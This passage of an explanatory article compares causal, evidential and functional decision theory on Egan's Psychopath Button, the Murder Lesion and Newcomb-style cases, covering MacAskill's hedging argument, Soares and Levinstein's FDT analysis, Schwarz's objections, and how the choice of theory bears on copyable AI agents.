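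MacAskill also estimates how much higher the stakes are for EDT than for CDT in the original cases. He would be about equally happy with $1,000 for certain or a 1% chance of $1 million, which makes the ratio in Newcomb's problem about 99 to 1. He imagines that Susan would still smoke if smoking had a small chance of putting her in the group at high risk of cancer, and that she would be indifferent if the chance were about 10%, which suggests a ratio of about 10 to 1. For the button, he imagines that he could kill all psychopaths only by firing a gun at his own head with one of its hundred chambers loaded. He wouldn't do it, so he puts the ratio above 99 to 1.

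The ratios come out in the order the account needs, with the button most favourable to EDT and smoking least. But they are one author's judgements about imagined trade-offs, not survey data. The informal polls that *Egan and Agents* mentions, of philosophers without training in decision theory, concerned Egan's original button and not the altered cases. Each ratio implies a credence in EDT above which a hedger should follow EDT:

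| Case | EDT's stakes to CDT's | Follow EDT if credence in it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking Lesion, MacAskill's estimate | about 10:1 | 9% |
| Newcomb's problem, MacAskill's estimate | about 99:1 | 1% |
| Psychopath Button, MacAskill's estimate | above 99:1 | less than 1% |
| Psychopath Button, illustrative numbers | 17:1 | 5.6% |
| Murder Lesion, illustrative numbers | 1:1 | 50% |

With the illustrative numbers, only someone whose credence in EDT is between 5.6% and about 9% will both let Susan smoke and tell Paul not to press the button. MacAskill's higher estimate for the button widens that range considerably.

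The Murder Lesion is harder for him. He suggests that people find it less convincing than the button because its stakes favour EDT less, which fits his explanation. But with Egan's payoffs and the credences used earlier for Mary, the stakes are equal, so anyone who gives EDT less than an even chance should tell her to shoot, and anyone who gives it more should tell Susan not to smoke. Hedging therefore can't support both of Egan's verdicts, that Mary shouldn't shoot and that Susan should smoke. If a miss costs Mary 30 instead of 10, as in Joyce's analysis, the stakes favour EDT by 11 to 1 and the conflict nearly disappears. To defend his explanation, he would have to say that readers imagine a figure closer to Joyce's than to Egan's.

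### Is this better than Joyce's explanation?

MacAskill raises three objections to using Joyce's account to explain what people think about Paul. One is that the account doesn't explain their reactions to the altered Smoking Lesion or the case of the wish and the gum. In both cases, CDT recommends the same act whatever the agent believes, so further deliberation wouldn't change the recommendation. Joyce would need a separate explanation for those reactions.

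MacAskill then changes the button so that it is wired to Paul's brain and kills all psychopaths as soon as Paul begins to intend to press it. Paul can't move gradually towards equilibrium, because the first step may kill him. Gathering evidence about himself now has a downside, so Joyce's requirement to do so no longer applies. CDT must therefore use Paul's initial credences, and it recommends forming the intention. Yet the wiring seems to make no difference to whether Paul should form the intention. Joyce might reply that Paul can revise his beliefs about what he will do without starting to intend anything, but in Joyce's model deliberation consists of those revisions.

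MacAskill gives most weight to his last objection, that pressing is merely optional on Joyce's account and Joyce has to explain away the opinion that it is a mistake. MacAskill argues that we should prefer an independently supported explanation that makes this opinion rational to one that makes it an error, unless the evidence of error is very strong.

As MacAskill notes, the two accounts are compatible, and they complement each other. At equilibrium, both acts have a value of 0 under CDT, but under EDT pressing is still worth 85 less than refraining. Any nonzero credence in EDT then breaks the tie in favour of refraining. So a follower of Joyce who is even slightly unsure of CDT can agree that Paul ought not to press.

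### Why the button might not count for much against CDT

On MacAskill's account, Egan's example is only a weak argument for EDT. If a credence of a few per cent in EDT is enough to make refraining right, then the conviction that Paul should refrain shows only that EDT deserves that much credence. The same goes for Newcomb's problem, where the usual prizes make a small credence in EDT enough to favour one-boxing.

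A fairer test would make the stakes equal for both theories. MacAskill suggests putting $10 in the transparent box and either $20 or nothing in the opaque one, so that each theory prefers its own recommendation by $10. He used to consider himself an enthusiastic one-boxer, but here he feels almost no inclination to take only the opaque box. He begins to feel it only when the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the transparent one. He infers that intuition supports CDT. A reader who would still take only the opaque box in the $20 case should draw the opposite conclusion.

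The other main argument for EDT is that people who take one box foreseeably end up richer. MacAskill constructs a case in which evidential reasoning about which theory to trust leads to worse results. Sophie faces Newcomb's problem with wishes instead of money. The opaque box may hold a wish that saves two million lives, and the transparent one holds a wish that saves one million. She is almost sure that the opaque box is full, but would be almost sure that it was empty if she took both. Her credence in EDT is 51%, but she regards her choice as evidence about which theory is correct, so that credence would rise to 52% if she took one box and fall to 40% if she took both.

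A causal hedger keeps the 51% credence fixed. Measured in millions of lives, one box is worth 2 and both boxes are worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98. An evidential hedger uses the conditional credences, which make both boxes worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. She takes both and can expect to save one million people instead of two. MacAskill concludes that hedging should be causal, and that this gives some support to CDT itself, since it would be odd to reason causally about theories and evidentially about boxes. The support is modest, because a committed evidentialist could accept Sophie's loss as the result of a very unusual belief about what her choice is evidence for.

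Someone who hedges between CDT and EDT may have to follow EDT even if they are more confident in CDT. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) considers an altruistic agent who is unsure between the two theories and whose decisions correlate with those of many other people. According to EDT, the agent's choice is evidence about what all the others will do, so much more depends on it. According to CDT, the agent can't influence the others' choices, so the stakes stay the same. With enough correlated agents, hedging therefore favours what EDT recommends. This makes hedging a less comfortable way to vindicate both of Egan's verdicts, because such an agent would have to follow EDT even in cases where it seems to give bad advice.

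### Can hedging justify the verdict as well as explain it?

The calculation assumes that the two theories' values are comparable. If one unit of value on CDT equaled twenty on EDT, Paul would need a credence in EDT above 54% before he should refrain. MacAskill answers that the theories agree whenever an act's evidence about an outcome matches its causal influence on it, as in most ordinary decisions, so those cases can fix a common scale. This is persuasive for EDT and CDT, which use the same values for outcomes and differ only in their probabilities. MacAskill leaves out other theories for simplicity, but including Benchmark Theory would strengthen the case for refraining, since refraining scores 38.5 higher than pressing on that theory.

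A deeper worry is that an agent can also be unsure whether to respond to uncertainty by hedging or by following whichever theory seems most likely to be correct. Choosing between these rules seems to require a further rule, which the agent could also be unsure about, and so on without end. MacAskill replies that the same complaint would count against all decision theory, because taking account of uncertainty about the facts while ignoring uncertainty about theories is no less arbitrary. He adds that the regress can stop once all the rules an agent takes seriously recommend the same act.

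If Paul is 90% sure of CDT, he should refrain if he hedges but press if he follows the likelier theory. MacAskill allows that in some cases there is no fact about what is most rational. He describes someone who divides her credence between a risk-neutral rule and a risk-averse one at every level of uncertainty about how to decide, so that her best option alternates between two acts forever. MacAskill can accept this as a rare oddity, but Paul's case is supposed to have a clear answer.

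In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) offers some motivation for taking such uncertainty into account but does not argue for it. MacAskill claims only that if people ought to hedge, their differing reactions to Susan and Paul make sense. Even if people do hedge, that would not show that they should. The people in the informal polls had no training in decision theory and presumably no considered view of EDT or CDT. At most, they found both ways of reasoning somewhat compelling, and treating that as credence in a theory requires a further step.

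Even if hedging is rational, it does not fully support Egan's claim that it would be irrational for Paul to press. Hedging makes refraining the right choice for someone who is unsure of CDT, but Egan's description of the case does not depend on Paul having doubts about decision theory. If Paul were certain that CDT is correct and evaluated his options using his initial credences, hedging would give him no reason to refrain.

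## What does functional decision theory say, and does the case matter for AI agents?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure, wherever that procedure is run or predicted. It gives Paul a reason not to press the button that involves neither hedging nor regret. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out the theory at length in *Functional Decision Theory*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares and Levinstein (2017) applied it to the psychopath button in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

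### Choosing the output of a procedure

Both papers introduce the theory with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, because the agent can't affect her twin's choice and defecting brings her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. EDT recommends cooperating, because her cooperation is good evidence that her twin cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates, but her reason is that she and her twin decide by the same method, so if it led her to defect, her twin would defect too.

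Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it holds between any two systems that compute the same function.

Soares and Levinstein write CDT and FDT as two versions of one formula. Let *s* be a state of the world, *P* the agent's credences, and *G* a diagram of what depends on what.

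CDT value of *A* = Σ *P*(*s* | do(act = *A*)) × *v*(*s* & *A*)

FDT value of *A* = Σ *P*(*s* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*) = *A*)) × *v*(*s* & *A*)

The "do" operator sets one item in the diagram to a chosen value, updates whatever depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT sets the agent's act, while FDT sets the conclusion that her reasoning reaches from her credences and her diagram. Under FDT, anything else that depends on that conclusion changes too, including a twin's choice or a predictor's forecast.

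FDT still ignores many correlations. It permits Susan to smoke, because her lesion does not depend on her reasoning. The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a variant of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent also takes both boxes. So to apply FDT, Paul has to know whether his psychopathy depends on his reasoning, as a twin's choice does, or is only correlated with his choice, as eye colour is.

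### Why an FDT agent leaves the button alone

Soares and Levinstein say there are several ways to model the button. In the one they find most natural, a psychopath is just someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Paul's decision procedure determines what he would do, and therefore both whether he presses and whether he is a psychopath. They accept that people are born one way or the other and that pressing can't cause the condition. But if Paul's procedure recommended pressing, he would be, and would always have been, the kind of person who does such things.

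They give no payoffs. On the figures used earlier, the verdict turns entirely on this assumption.

| Psychopathy is | Credence that Paul is a psychopath, supposing his procedure says "press" | FDT value of pressing | FDT value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| settled by his procedure | 1 | −90 | 0 |
| a fixed condition | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

On the first line, the instability disappears. A CDT agent who is sure he will refrain is tempted to press, but an FDT agent who is just as sure still values pressing at −90, because when she imagines her procedure choosing to press, she also imagines being a psychopath. She can therefore decide without finding an equilibrium or testing whether her choice is ratifiable.

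Paul doesn't have to be convinced of the assumption either, because the general form of the theory lets an agent spread credence over several diagrams. If his credence in the first line is *q*, pressing is worth 5 − 95*q*, so he should refrain whenever *q* is above about 5.3%.

This assumption is open to doubt, though, because a disposition covers many circumstances and pressing this button is one act in one of them. If Paul's procedure led him to press the button but gave the same humane answers everywhere else, he would not obviously be a psychopath. Soares and Levinstein's argument works only if this one act is enough to make him one or if his other answers would change too.

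### Why the same theory shoots Alfred

The Murder Lesion, in which a brain lesion makes people more likely both to shoot and to miss, was an alleged counterexample to FDT. Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot, can't change whether she has the lesion. If it influences her decision, FDT seems to give the same unstable advice as CDT.

Soares and Levinstein answer that the lesion cannot influence what FDT recommends. FDT is a fixed function, so the same beliefs and values produce the same recommendation in a healthy brain and a damaged one. If people with the lesion shoot more often, the lesion must sometimes bypass the recommendation. In their version, a fifth of people have the lesion, and everyone has one of two kinds of wiring. One kind sometimes makes people shoot automatically, and the other sometimes automatically stops them from shooting. Otherwise, people with either kind follow FDT.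 The lesion affects which kind a person is likely to have.

FDT's advice matters only to people who are free to follow it, and a fifth of them have the lesion regardless of what FDT recommends. With Joyce's payoffs, shooting has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting.

People who shoot may still do badly. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion have the shooting wiring, 90% of people without it have the abstaining wiring, and the wiring takes over 90% of the time. More than half of those who shoot then have the lesion, and shooters lose 11.8 on average. Yet if FDT advised everyone to hold fire, the population's average result would fall from −3.94 to −4.14, because most of the bad shots are automatic and would happen whatever FDT advised.

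According to a footnote, the button could also be modelled this way. Psychopathy would then affect Paul's behaviour without passing through his reasoning, and on the earlier figures FDT would recommend pressing. So the different diagrams are the only reason FDT agrees with Egan about Paul but not about Mary. Using different diagrams has some justification, because shaky hands are not a disposition to choose, but that justification would fail if "psychopath" meant someone with an inborn deficit that exists whatever he would decide.

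### What links pressing to psychopathy?

Participants in LessWrong discussions of the button have raised the same issue, in one case by going through the ways psychopathy could affect the choice. If psychopathy damages the ability to reason, Paul may be unable to follow any advice. If it works through values, a person who isn't a psychopath would refuse out of horror at the killing before reaching the calculation that Egan attributes to Paul. If it works in some other way, pressing because of a sound argument is no sign of psychopathy, even if pressing in general is. The wiring model is an example of this last possibility, so it differs from Egan's case, where pressing must be a bad sign even when Paul has reasoned his way to it.

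Another complaint is that the case confuses the chance that a psychopath would press with the chance that someone who presses is a psychopath. Egan does not confuse them, because he stipulates the second chance directly. But his stipulation is strong, since the two chances can differ widely. If 1% of people are psychopaths, and 90% of them would press but only 1% of everyone else would, then about 48% of pressers are psychopaths. For that figure to reach 95%, no more than about one in 2,100 ordinary people could press.

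A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* argues that Paul's causal diagram should include "if I push the button, I will be a psychopath", and that CDT then gets the case right. The commenter adds that if pressing has no such effect, Paul should not be confident that only psychopaths press. But he can be confident of this without any such effect, just as smoke can be near-certain evidence of fire without causing it. An arrow from pressing to psychopathy is wrong if it stands for causation, and if it stands for some other dependence, the result is much closer to FDT than to CDT. The post's author made a similar reply about Newcomb's problem, where the commenter wanted an arrow from the choice back to the prediction.

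Another comment under the same post borrows from epidemiology. Epidemiologists often estimate a treatment's effect on the people who actually take it, which can differ from its effect on everyone. On this view, CDT goes wrong by ignoring what a person's natural choice reveals about how the treatment would affect them. On average, pressing would harm people who would naturally press and benefit people who would naturally refrain. Paul doesn't yet know which group he belongs to, so the proposal brings back the instability that Joyce's account was meant to resolve.

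### Supposing the impossible

FDT can't be applied without the right diagram, and nobody has a general method for finding it. Methods exist for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a counterpart for subjunctive dependence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. We would need such a method to decide between −90 and 5 in Paul's case.

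FDT also requires an agent to imagine her decision procedure giving a different answer. But a function has only one output for a given input, so this is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 having a different sum. No satisfactory account of such logical counterfactuals exists, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They regard the problem as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different choice.

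Schwarz is less optimistic in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he published the objections he had raised as a journal referee for Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever can be derived from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT in fact tells Paul to refrain, supposing that it tells him to press would imply both that he is a psychopath and that he is not.

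Schwarz also asks whether supposing that the procedure gives a different answer to this problem changes its answers to others. If it doesn't, Paul's character may hardly change. If it does, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because a different act has advantages in a different situation. He wonders why the theory doesn't use the ordinary supposition that one is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. That would suit the button case, where the argument is already about kinds of people, but Paul would still need to know what else is true of the kind of person who presses the button.

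### Which agent does better?

Soares and Levinstein think CDT, in Joyce's version, gets the button "close to right". Their CDT agent ends up confident that she will refrain, but she may toss a heavily biased mental coin and occasionally press. Joyce permits this but doesn't require it. Soares and Levinstein assume she does it, because her beliefs should be well calibrated. If she often reaches an equilibrium in which she gives herself an 8.6% chance of pressing, yet never presses, she is misjudging herself. If she corrected the error, pressing would look attractive again.

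In the Murder Lesion, if shooting and the lesion are almost perfectly correlated, a CDT agent who randomises shoots a quarter of the time and averages −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0. The paper adds that she shoots 25% of the time however strong the correlation is, which is a mistake. In equilibrium, her credence that she has the lesion is 25%, and on Joyce's original frequencies that requires about a 32% chance of shooting. The complaint that CDT agents do worse than people who never shoot is also awkward for FDT, because FDT agents who shoot can do worse on average than people who abstain. Soares and Levinstein attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, and a causal decision theorist could say the same about the lesion.

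Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus, in which Death's predictions are perfect, is a harder case for CDT. For $1, the man can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict, which gives him an even chance of surviving instead of none. If he values his life at $1,000, buying the coin is worth $499 under CDT and going to at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more, so CDT recommends against buying the coin, while FDT recommends buying it. Schwarz reports that most causal decision theorists do not accept that CDT is wrong here.

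He also disputes the general claim that FDT agents do better. They often do if we count the problems they avoid because of how they decide, but not if we compare people who are already in the same situation. In the button case, a man who is in fact sane would gain 10 by pressing, and he gives that up if he follows FDT. Soares and Levinstein would answer that nobody who presses is sane.

Schwarz tests this way of treating settled facts with his Procreation case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children, even though the man already exists. One defender replies that the father's own existence did not depend on the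 choice in the same way, so the two men faced different problems and their decisions are not linked. Schwarz answers that the man needs only some reason to believe that he and his father faced the same problem.

### Agents that can be copied

Yudkowsky and Soares think the choice of theory is especially important in computer science, because programs are easier to copy than brains and their behaviour is often easier to predict. They expect that AI systems will often face Newcomb-like problems with one another. Programmers may also create such problems by acting on predictions of what a system will do. Two copies of a program with the same input run the same procedure, so they are a real example of the psychological twins that philosophers imagine. Nobody copies or predicts Paul, so FDT applies to his case only through the assumption about psychopathy.

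A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* describes three identical autopilots that send commands to a circuit that follows the majority. Each can work out that the other two will agree, so its own command makes no difference unless they have failed, in which case it should divert to the nearest airport. CDT therefore seems to make all three divert a plane that is working perfectly. Schwarz replies that a better design would have each autopilot decide as if the others were absent. But he finds a version with three human pilots perplexing, because they should apparently vote to carry on, while CDT seems to recommend that none of them do. The commenter doesn't think FDT would do better and expects it to crash the plane.

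Schwarz would use CDT if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, and he would make the agent care about what happens to others. Such an agent cooperates with its twin because it cares about the twin's losses. A defender of FDT objects that this makes up for a faulty decision theory by changing the agent's goals, when the thought experiments are meant to test the theory with the goals held fixed. Changing the goals would also work in the button case, since a CDT agent that minded killing psychopaths enough would not press the button, whatever it believed about itself.
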